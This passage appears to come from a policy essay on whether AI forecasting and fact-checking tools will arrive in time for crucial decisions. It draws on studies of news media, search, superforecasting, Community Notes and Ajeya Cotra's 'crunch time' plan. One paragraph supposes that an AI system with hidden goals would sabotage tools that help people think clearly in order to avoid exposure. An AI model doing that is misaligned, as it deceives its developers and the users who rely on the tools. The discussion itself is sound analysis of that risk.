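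Pew Research Center's *Public Knowledge of Current Affairs Little Changed by News and Information Revolutions* (2007) compares a survey of 1,502 American adults with surveys from around 1989. Americans knew about as much as they had before gaining 24-hour cable news and the internet. In 2007, 69% could name the vice president, down from 74%, but 76% knew which party controlled the House of Representatives, up from 68%.

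Five questions were identical in both years. On these, people at each level of education did worse than people with similar schooling had done in 1989:

| Education | At least four right in 1989 | At least four right in 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| College graduates | 80% | 74% |
| Some college | 59% | 51% |
| High school or less | 41% | 30% |

This doesn't prove that anybody knew less, because the share of Americans with a degree had risen from 17% to 27%. If the best-informed people who would once have stopped at high school now go to college, the average can fall in both groups. Press coverage also matters, since the trade deficit was much bigger news in 1989. Still, Americans had more schooling and far more access to news in 2007, but their average knowledge hadn't noticeably improved.

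The political scientist Markus Prior offered an explanation in *News vs. Entertainment* (2005). When American television had only a few channels, broadcasters showed the news in the early evening and again late at night. Many people who wanted entertainment watched the news because nothing else was on, and they learned some politics by accident. Cable and the internet let them choose entertainment instead, while people who liked news could get as much as they wanted.

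Prior tested this by asking 2,358 Americans in 2002 to rank types of television programme and answer questions about politics, then questioning 1,650 of them again a year later. Among people with neither cable nor internet access at home, liking news made little difference to how much they knew about politics. Among people with both, those who liked news best knew about 27% more than those who disliked it. In this second group, people who ranked news among their top three types of programme had about an 82% chance of voting, compared with 64% for people who were indifferent to news or disliked it.

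The evidence is better for cable than for the internet. When Prior repeated the analysis with older surveys, internet access didn't widen the knowledge gap. The pattern may also be largely American. Haugsgjerd, Hesstvedt and Karlsen (2021), in *Increased Media Choice and Political Knowledge Gaps*, compared 18 established democracies between 1996 and 2015, when the share of people using the internet daily rose from 7% to over 80%. In most of them, they found no sign that political knowledge had become more unequal. They suggest that social media still exposes people to news they weren't looking for.

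If Prior is right, early television informed people who hadn't asked for information, mainly because they had so little choice of what to watch. That gives the redundancy objection some support, but the benefit was a side effect of the technology, and the next technology removed it.

### Digital media and radio

The evidence on digital media is more favourable. *A systematic review of worldwide causal and correlational evidence on digital media* (Lorenz-Spreen, Oswald and colleagues, 2022) examined 496 articles. Most of those on political participation found that it rose with digital media use. Most of those on political knowledge found the same, though the results were less consistent. The 24 articles with causal evidence mostly agreed. Many of the benefits were in emerging democracies in South America, Africa and South Asia. However, digital media use was also associated with less trust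 in institutions and more polarisation.

The review counts the direction of each result, not its size, and the beneficial results may be partly due to weaker research. For a group of outcomes that included participation, knowledge and trust, studies that didn't share their data reported 103 beneficial links and 33 harmful ones, while studies that did reported 19 and 14. The fall in trust is also hard to interpret, because people who stop trusting a government that lies to them are judging it more accurately.

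The effects of radio can depend greatly on how people use it. As Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues recount, broadcasters in Rwanda used it to incite the massacre of the Tutsi minority. After the genocide, a radio soap opera written to reconcile Hutu and Tutsi reduced prejudice in a year-long field experiment. In northern Europe, public broadcasting seems to limit how much digital media increases support for the far right.

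### Does searching for the truth help?

Search engines are closer to reasoning tools, because people use them to check claims. Social media companies, charities and governments have encouraged people to check suspicious-looking news by searching online.

Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023), in *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, ran five experiments to test the advice to check news by searching online. In the first, they showed 3,006 Americans articles less than 48 hours old and encouraged a randomly chosen group to search online before judging them. Six professional fact-checkers judged the same articles. People encouraged to search were 5.7 percentage points more likely to believe a false or misleading article, a relative increase of 19%.

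In the second experiment, people judged an article, searched, and judged it again. Of those who had correctly called a false article false, 17.6% switched to believing it, while only 5.8% of those who had wrongly believed it switched the other way. A third experiment had similar results with articles three to six months old, so the problem wasn't just that fact-checkers hadn't had time to respond.

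For the fifth experiment, participants installed a browser extension that recorded what Google showed them. Searching appeared to do harm only when the results included poor sources. People often got such results by pasting in the article's headline or web address. Of these searches, 77% returned at least one unreliable site, compared with 21% of other searches. One article warned of an "engineered famine", a phrase that reliable publications don't use. No search that included "famine" but not "engineered" returned an unreliable site, but 63% of searches with both words did.

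Searching also made people more likely to believe true articles. In the fifth experiment, it raised belief in true articles by 15 points and in false ones by 10.7. At those rates, searching adds more true beliefs than false ones if at least 42% of the articles people check are true. In the second experiment, the increases were 2.1 points for true articles and 7.1 for false ones, so at least 77% of the articles would have to be true. Most of the news people read is true, but that may not hold for the stories they choose to check.

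Searching online does help some people. In *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, 104 people watched misleading videos and then searched the internet, after which their average rating of the videos' credibility fell from 2.2 to 1.9. The sample was small, and these viewers were fairly sceptical to begin with. Together with the experiments by Aslett and colleagues, this study suggests that the effect of a search depends a lot on the results, which depend partly on the user's skill.

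### Weather forecasters and political experts

Weather forecasting is probably the best example of a technology that made human judgement much more accurate. In 1922 the British scientist Lewis Fry Richardson published a forecast calculated by hand from the laws of physics. It predicted an enormous change in air pressure over six hours, but the pressure had hardly changed. In 1950 a team in the United States made the first successful forecasts of this kind on ENIAC, an early electronic computer, which needed about 24 hours to predict the next 24. In recent decades, forecasts for three to ten days ahead have improved by about one day per decade, so a six-day forecast is about as good as a five-day forecast was ten years earlier.

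Faster computers, which were not invented for meteorology, account for a large part of this. But forecasts also require data on current weather, so governments set up weather stations, launched balloons and satellites, and agreed to share the data across borders, even during the Cold War. Forecasters also compare their predictions with the actual weather every day, so they soon find out whether a change to their methods has helped. Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau invented the Brier score for this purpose in 1950. The AI hurricane models that now do so well were trained on the archives that weather services kept.

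Political experts had the same computers and news, but hardly anyone checked how accurate their forecasts were. Starting in the 1980s, the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected tens of thousands of forecasts from 284 people who advised or commented on politics and economics for a living. On average, their forecasts were only slightly more accurate than random guessing, and less accurate than simple rules such as assuming that a recent trend will continue. The experts who appeared most in the media tended to be less accurate.

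In 2011 IARPA, a research agency for the US intelligence services, started a forecasting tournament for research teams. Tetlock, the psychologist Barbara Mellers and their colleagues entered with the Good Judgment Project, which recruited thousands of volunteers online. It gave some of them about an hour of training in probability, put some into teams, and grouped the best performers together as superforecasters. It then combined the forecasts, giving more weight to people with good records, and moved the result further from 50%. In the first year, the project beat IARPA's control group by about 60%.

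The tournament is unusually good evidence of what deliberate work can add, because the control group could use the same internet, so everyone had much the same access to information. The training alone improved accuracy by about 10%. But the internet also contributed a lot, since recruiting thousands of volunteers and keeping them informed by post would have been very expensive.

Governments and large companies have made little use of superforecasters, so better forecasts didn't necessarily lead to better decisions. Weather forecasts, by contrast, reach people who already know what they'll do with them, such as a farmer who wants to harvest before it rains.

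### An encyclopaedia that anyone can edit

The web made it possible for strangers to write an encyclopaedia together. On its own, a page that anyone can edit is at least as useful for spreading rumours as for correcting them. Wikipedia, which started in 2001, added rules that articles must be neutral, that editors can't publish their own research, and that readers must be able to check disputed claims in a reliable published source. The last rule lets two editors who know little about a subject settle an argument, because they only have to check whether the source supports the claim.

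In 2005 the journal *Nature* asked experts to review 42 pairs of science articles from Wikipedia and *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. They found about four errors per article in Wikipedia and three in *Britannica*, though Britannica disputed the method. That year, a false claim linking the journalist John Seigenthaler to the Kennedy assassinations stayed on Wikipedia for about four months. Wikipedia then stopped unregistered visitors from creating articles and later tightened its rules about living people.

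Nobody can say exactly how much Wikipedia's rules contribute, because there is no equally popular version without them to compare it with. The rules also depend on institutions outside the web. If no newspapers or journals checked facts, editors would have few reliable sources to cite.

### Notes that both sides find helpful

Community Notes, on the social media site X, is the most relevant case for AI, because AI systems now write many of the notes. Users propose a short correction to a misleading post, and other users rate it. X shows the note only if people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025), in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, call this a "bridging-based" algorithm. In simplified form, it explains each rating as a sum:

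Rating = average rating + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's slant)

The algorithm estimates all of these from the pattern of ratings, and X uses the note's helpfulness score to decide whether to show it. Suppose 80 left-leaning and 20 right-leaning users rate two notes. If 95% of the left and 5% of the right find the first note helpful, it gets 77 votes. If 65% of each side find the second helpful, it gets 65. A simple vote would favour the first note, but the algorithm attributes most of that note's support to its slant and scores the second higher.

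Two large studies have estimated how much the notes reduce sharing. The other is by Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues (2026), in *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on X (formerly Twitter)*:

| | Slaughter and colleagues | Chuai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Posts studied | 40,078 | 237,180 |
| Period | March to June 2023 | October 2022 to June 2024 |
| Fall in reposts after the note appeared | 46.1% | 61.2% |
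| Fall in reposts over the whole period | 11.6% | 14.9% |

The notes work well but appear late. In both studies, roughly a quarter of reposts were still to come when the note appeared (the last row divided by the one above it). Chuai and colleagues found that these posts got half of their reposts in a little over six hours on average, while the median note took 18 hours to appear. They estimate that total reposts would have fallen by 52.3% if every note had appeared after two hours.

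Fortune (2025) described a study in which more than 90% of notes were never published. For the rest, the average wait fell from over 100 days in 2022 to 14 days in 2025. Those waits are much longer than Chuai and colleagues measured, presumably because the two studies covered different sets of notes. Neither of the studies of sharing establishes whether people who saw a note changed their minds.

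General AI models have since made writing notes much easier. X began allowing automated writers in 2025. According to R Street's *AI Writers on Community Notes* (2026), 24 AI accounts wrote 31,464 notes between September 2025 and March 2026, or 7.4% of the total. X showed 18% of them, more than double the rate for notes by people. Indicator, which covers online deception, found that eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of all visible notes in the first three weeks of May 2026.

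Whether AI writes better notes than people do is not settled. In a field test described in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026), X showed 18% of the human notes and 13% of the AI notes. The AI notes were at a disadvantage because they came later and the algorithm penalises notes with few ratings. Raters judged 1.1% of the AI notes unhelpful, compared with 4.1% of the human notes.

Human raters still decide which notes X shows. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026) describes the AI writers as adding speed and coverage while people keep that authority. In February 2026, X combined AI writing and human rating more closely by introducing a version in which its own assistant, Grok, drafts a note and then revises it in response to users' ratings and suggestions (*How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*, 2026). In both arrangements,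 general AI progress made the AI writer possible, and the earlier deliberate work provided a way to choose between its drafts.

But a general assistant may also be drawing people away from the purpose-built system. Users can now ask Grok whether a post is true. The economist Thomas Renault and colleagues found that people proposed substantially fewer notes after Grok arrived, according to Indicator. They don't claim that Grok caused the decline, but they suspect that people use it as a substitute. If so, users will get answers much faster, and about any post they choose. But they will lose the requirement that people with opposing views find the answer helpful, and readers who don't think to ask will see no correction.

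### How far does the analogy go?

A chat assistant can weigh information, which books, broadcasts and search results can't do. For example, it could search for "famine" as well as "engineered famine", notice that only unreliable sites use the longer phrase, and tell the user so. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, an ordinary assistant made people somewhat more accurate, even though it flattered them and nobody had built it to improve their accuracy. This is a good reason to expect more from AI than from print or search.

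It is a weaker answer to the problem Prior described. An assistant can't correct a false belief that its user never mentions, and a person who avoids the news may use AI mostly for entertainment. AI could still help these people if it appeared in places they already visit, as Community Notes does, but somebody has to decide to put it there.

The historical comparison is also unfair to general technologies. Weather services and the Good Judgment Project have excellent evidence of success partly because they scored their forecasts as part of their work. Nobody ran a controlled test of the printing press, so it may have greatly improved people's beliefs about medicine or geography without leaving similar evidence.

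Failed institutions are easy to forget, but leaving them out would exaggerate the value of deliberate work. Before Wikipedia, its founders ran Nupedia, an online encyclopaedia with expert authors and a seven-stage review, which finished only about two dozen articles in three years. The advice to look up suspicious news was also a deliberate effort, and in experiments by Aslett and colleagues, following it made people more likely to believe false stories.

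Long delays make the older cases even harder to interpret. So much changed in Europe between the first printed books and the first scientific journals that nobody can isolate print's effect. AI may not follow the same timetable. AI writers' share of the notes that X showed rose from about 11% in December 2025 to more than half by May 2026. But X already had the raters and the algorithm, which had taken several years to develop.

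A defender of the objection can reply that much of this work was barely planned. Volunteers worked out most of Wikipedia's rules as problems arose, and Wikipedia began as a side project to feed articles to Nupedia. When X opened Community Notes to automated writers, independent developers soon supplied the bots. Perhaps people will build whatever institutions AI needs in the same way, without a charity or government organising the work.

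Some of these tools quite likely did arise spontaneously, but they still took work. Wikipedia's volunteers were trying to produce something of public benefit. Their success shows that a reasoning tool may not need a large budget or a central plan, but not that it can appear without anyone's effort. The other cases are harder to call spontaneous. Volunteers couldn't have launched weather satellites, and the Good Judgment Project began because an intelligence agency was willing to pay to find out whose forecasts were accurate.

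## Would tools that arrive just in time arrive too late?

A tool can become accurate enough before an important decision and still come too late, because people need time to test it, get permission to use it and learn when to trust it. In a government, this could easily take longer than the nine months or so that a good forecasting scaffold gains over plain models. The redundancy objection's fourth premise, that all this happens before crunch time, looks doubtful for slow organisations. It looks much more plausible for AI companies, whose staff already use AI for most of their work.

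### Cotra's plan for crunch time

Ajeya Cotra described crunch time most fully in an October 2025 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast. Once AI can do most AI research, companies will by default use nearly all of its labour to make better AI. Cotra wants them to redirect much of that labour to the problems AI creates. AI could work on keeping the next generation of AI under control, fixing security holes, preparing for engineered diseases, and helping people find the truth and agree on policies.

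People have used new technologies this way before. For example, police used cars to chase criminals who were escaping in cars. Cotra thinks AI will be a harder case because there may be only about 12 months between automated AI research and a superintelligence that nobody can control.

The plan needs at least six months or a year in which AI is very useful but still controllable. It could also fail if AI becomes brilliant at AI research and little else. Cotra expects AI to be weaker at tasks further from machine-learning research and software engineering. She says AI for reasoning, moral philosophy, negotiation and policy design "just may not be that good" by default.

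This contradicts the objection's first premise, but Cotra also gives a good reply. AI that excels at AI research could help improve AI's weaker skills, if somebody directs it to. Charities could then spend most of their money on computing rather than salaries.

Cotra's main worry is that nobody will direct AI labour to safety. A company with AI labour equal to 100,000 very capable people might put the equivalent of only 100 on safety. Wiblin (2026) notes in *Ajeya Cotra on whether it’s crazy that every AI company’s safety plan* that no company has committed to a figure. Charities may also be slow to act. At Coefficient Giving, where Cotra then worked, a grant proposal could pass through two to four layers of staff, and she didn't know what process would suit a billion-dollar grant for AI labour.

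Trust is another obstacle. If an AI system secretly has goals that conflict with its developers', it has a reason to sabotage tools that help people think clearly, since clearer thinking might expose it. People would have to check its work, which takes time, or rely on it and risk being misled.

Cotra advises starting with whatever takes a long time to set up and leaving the rest to future AI. She gives three examples: stockpiles of protective equipment, public familiarity with ideas such as a US–China treaty to slow AI, and AI adoption in government. Red tape makes adoption harder for governments than for companies, so companies could end up with far better tools than their regulators. Even if AI drafts an excellent treaty, American and Chinese officials will probably still have to meet and talk it through.

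### A simple timing model

A short formula shows how these delays combine:

Month in use = C − L + A

Suppose general AI progress alone would make the tool accurate enough in month C. Deliberate work would make it accurate enough L months sooner, and people would then take A months to adopt it. The tool helps if people are using it before month D, when they have to decide.

Suppose a tool would be accurate enough by month 16, deliberate work brings that forward by nine months, adoption takes 12 months, and the decision is in month 18. The tool is in use in month 16 − 9 + 12 = 19, a month too late. Halving the adoption delay brings this forward to month 13. With these invented numbers, neither the lead nor faster adoption is enough without the other:

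| Deliberate lead | Adoption delay | In use | Compared with the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 months | Month 28 | 10 months late |
| None | 6 months | Month 22 | 4 months late |
| 9 months | 12 months | Month 19 | 1 month late |
| 9 months | 6 months | Month 13 | 5 months early |

Having a tool a month earlier helps exactly as much as shortening its adoption by a month, so effort should go to whichever is easier. Hobbyists and start-ups already provide most of the extra lead time for short-range forecasting tools, so speeding up adoption is the better target there.

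Faster AI progress strengthens the case for working on adoption. Suppose progress doubles in speed and this brings the decision forward to month 9. The tool would be accurate by month 8, and the lead would shrink to 4.5 months. With a 12-month adoption delay, the tool wouldn't be in use until month 15.5, and even with a six-month delay it would miss the decision by two weeks. AI may speed up some of the paperwork, but it won't make a ministry's committees meet twice as often.

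Much of the adoption process can start before the tool is good enough, though the formula assumes that none of it does. A ministry could use today's weaker tools to settle who may consult them, which files they may read and how staff should record forecasts, then switch to a better model later. If this preparation takes 12 months and starts now, the ministry can use the default tool as soon as it is accurate, in month 16. That is two months before the decision, even without a deliberate lead.

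In this version, nobody needed to build the tool early, as the objection says, but somebody still had to prepare the ministry, because better models wouldn't have done that. Forethought recommends this kind of preparation, including standard templates, clear documentation and saved examples of good work. This preparation helps much less if every new model needs a fresh security review, so officials should approve a type of tool and set a standard test for each new version.

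The objection can also hold for some users but not others. An AI company might adopt a new adviser in a month, and would then have the default tool by month 17. Its regulator, with a 12-month delay, would wait until month 28.

### How fast are people adopting AI?

In May 2026, 45.2% of employed American adults used generative AI for work, up from 40.7% six months earlier (Nordqvist, 2026, *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI*). At that pace, the share would reach 90% in about five more years. AI accounted for only 6.3% of all working hours, or about 14% of users' hours if users work as much as everyone else. Another survey found that 28% of employees use AI at least weekly (Chalfant, 2026, *Polls show how AI is changing the workplace*).

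These figures don't show how many people use AI for forecasts or policy advice. Kemp (2026) reports in *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* that frequent users spend less time searching and writing, but most notice no change in collaboration or mental effort. This suggests they mainly use AI to do familiar tasks faster.

People also ignore good advice that they already have. Some AI investors post claims that their own products would correct, and Alexander points out in Astral Codex Ten that governments keep some policies that no honest expert supports. Adding an AI expert may change nothing. Alexander hopes that a run of good AI forecasts in the late 2020s and early 2030s will gradually make people more willing to listen, but that would be much too slow for a 12-month window.

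But AI forecasters may win trust faster than human ones have. Alexander expects people to accept a probability like 11% more readily from a machine, since they already imagine AI thinking in such numbers. A well-known product can also build a reputation that all its users can cite, whereas anyone who hires superforecasters has to explain to colleagues what superforecasters are.

### How long does a track record take?

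A cautious official would want to see results before trusting a tool, and these can take years to collect. In Metaculus's spring 2026 tournament, the professionals' 1.25-point lead over 99 questions had a margin of error of about 3.6 points either way. The margin shrinks with the square root of the number of questions. To separate a gap of 1.25 from zero, Metaculus would need about:

99 × (3.62 / 1.25)² ≈ 830 questions

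Collecting 830 questions would take more than eight such tournaments, or nearly three years at three a year. That estimate is optimistic, because if the true gap is 1.25, a sample of that size has only about an even chance of showing a significant difference. For an 80% chance, Metaculus would need roughly 1,700 questions, or 17 tournaments.

By then, the record would mostly describe systems that nobody uses. AI forecasters have been improving by about 0.9 points a month, so six weeks of progress would exceed the gap.

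More questions per season would give a result much sooner. If the professionals had answered all 297 of the bots' scored questions, three seasons would be enough, and a single season of 830 questions could give a result in about four months. But somebody would then have to pay ten professionals to make 8,300 forecasts instead of 990, and the extra questions would have to be about separate events.

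However, few buyers need to know whether a tool is 1.25 points behind the professionals. The spring result already made it unlikely that the bots were more than about five points worse. For a ministry that employs no professional forecasters, that is reason enough to start using AI for ordinary short-range questions. For such questions, the default has probably already produced an adequate track record, thanks partly to Metaculus.

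Testing a system on a narrower subject takes much longer. If ten of the 99 questions were about AI policy, the margin of error on those ten would be at least 11 points either way, so an official couldn't tell from them whether a system that predicts petrol prices well is also good at predicting AI treaties.

### Has crunch time begun?

In September 2026, Anthropic published figures on how much of its research is done by AI, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Leading a task roughly means doing most of it from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. Claude led or collaborated on more than 90% of the work, but did none of it fully autonomously.

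To get these figures, Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from its internal records. Claude investigated how staff did them, and a separate Claude model rated the level of automation. Claude may overrate its own part, and the tasks it leads may be the less important ones. But if Anthropic used the same method for both months, errors in the ratings are unlikely to explain such a large rise.

The effect on the pace of research is less clear. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic said in August that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. It has also estimated that doubling overall progress would take about ten times the productivity gain it sees among its staff. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, disputes this in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, and guesses that progress would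 double if staff worked about five times as fast. If Redwood is right and staff really had become four times as productive, progress would already be nearly twice as fast.

Claude's research judgement is also improving. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes a test in which Claude chose the next step at difficult points in real research sessions. Its success rate against human researchers rose from 51% in November 2025 to 64% in April 2026. This supports the objection's first premise for judgement about AI research, though research sessions give much faster feedback than policy does.

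People also already face some very consequential decisions. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report based on more than two dozen sources, describes debates over whether to release future frontier models and whether to train new ones at all. The early part of crunch time has probably begun, but Cotra's 12 months probably haven't started, because she counts them from the automation of AI research, and people still supervise or share nearly all of that work.

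Mills also reports that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. This affects the objection's second premise, because a skill that stays inside a company doesn't reach other people's products. If companies in the timing example keep the first model that is accurate enough to themselves for six months, outsiders' default date moves from month 16 to month 22. Even with a nine-month lead, a six-month adoption delay means the tool is in use in month 19, which is again too late.

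Cotra warned that outsiders might lose access to the best models because of secrecy or high prices, but she expected leading companies to be close in capability and still selling their models at the start of crunch time. Safety now seems a more important reason for holding models back, and it is a good one, since better forecasts wouldn't justify releasing a model that nobody can control.

According to Mills, companies might still offer limited access through products for business, science, mathematics and other fields. Governments and charities could ask now for similar access for forecasting and policy analysis. Cotra suggests that funders also own chips or AI-related shares, so that they can still afford computing if its price jumps. Funders who own chips would also need an agreement to run the latest models on them.

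### If there is more time

Supporters of the objection can reply that AI progress may slow enough for the default tools to arrive in time. The Decoder reports that Anthropic has said it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or pausing frontier development. OpenAI told Axios that its new safety requirements could slow its releases. Cotra would like the transition to take ten years or more instead of one, preferably in small steps.

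In the timing example, the default tool becomes accurate two months before the decision. If AI progress runs at half speed and the decision moves back in proportion, the gap grows to four months, which is still much shorter than the 12-month adoption delay. At a tenth of the speed, the gap is 20 months, and the default tool is in use eight months before the decision. The objection would therefore succeed at the pace Cotra prefers, but not with a modest slowdown.

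This assumes that the decision date depends on AI progress. When the date is fixed, as it is for most elections and treaty conferences, slower progress only delays the tools. Governments and companies would also have to use whatever tools they had at the time to decide on the slowdown.

Some decisions can wait. In the original example, a ministry that postpones its decision by two months gets the tool in time. Countries could probably wait years to divide resources in space, but a company can't wait long to decide on a release if a rival is about to launch a similar model. A government can sometimes split the decision, for example by signing a one-year agreement now and leaving the permanent terms until it has better advice. This works best when little harm will happen in the meantime and the better advice has a real chance of changing the outcome.

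### Could early adoption entrench a poor tool?

Hurrying adoption carries a risk that Forethought calls "trust lock-in". People adopt tools they trust, and they tend to trust tools that many others have adopted. A mediocre tool that arrives first may therefore be hard to replace, especially if its maker's commercial interests lead the tool to recommend itself and criticise its rivals. Somebody with a political agenda could also build a fact-checker that seems neutral but favours one side.

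Forethought replies that some tool will be first anyway. If the people most worried about lock-in hold back, less careful builders will get the advantage. This is a good argument for a careful builder to start early, but it is less reassuring to a ministry, which can wait and see which tool turns out best.

The risk is probably small where users can see scores. Makers of forecasting bots move quickly to new models because tournament results show what they lose by staying with an old one. Fact-checking has no such scores, and Forethought considers lock-in the central danger there. Building a good fact-checker currently takes editorial judgement and expertise, and responsible organisations tend to have more of both. As AI takes over the development work, anyone who can pay for the computing will be able to build a convincing one.

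Buyers can reduce the risk by making it easy to switch. A ministry could sign short contracts, keep its questions and past forecasts in a format that any tool can read, and run a rival tool on the same questions a few times a year. Forethought also suggests that organisations with good incentives but little money publish evaluations of other people's tools, which may cost less than building tools of their own. If ten ministries can rely on the same evaluation, each has less testing to do before using a tool.
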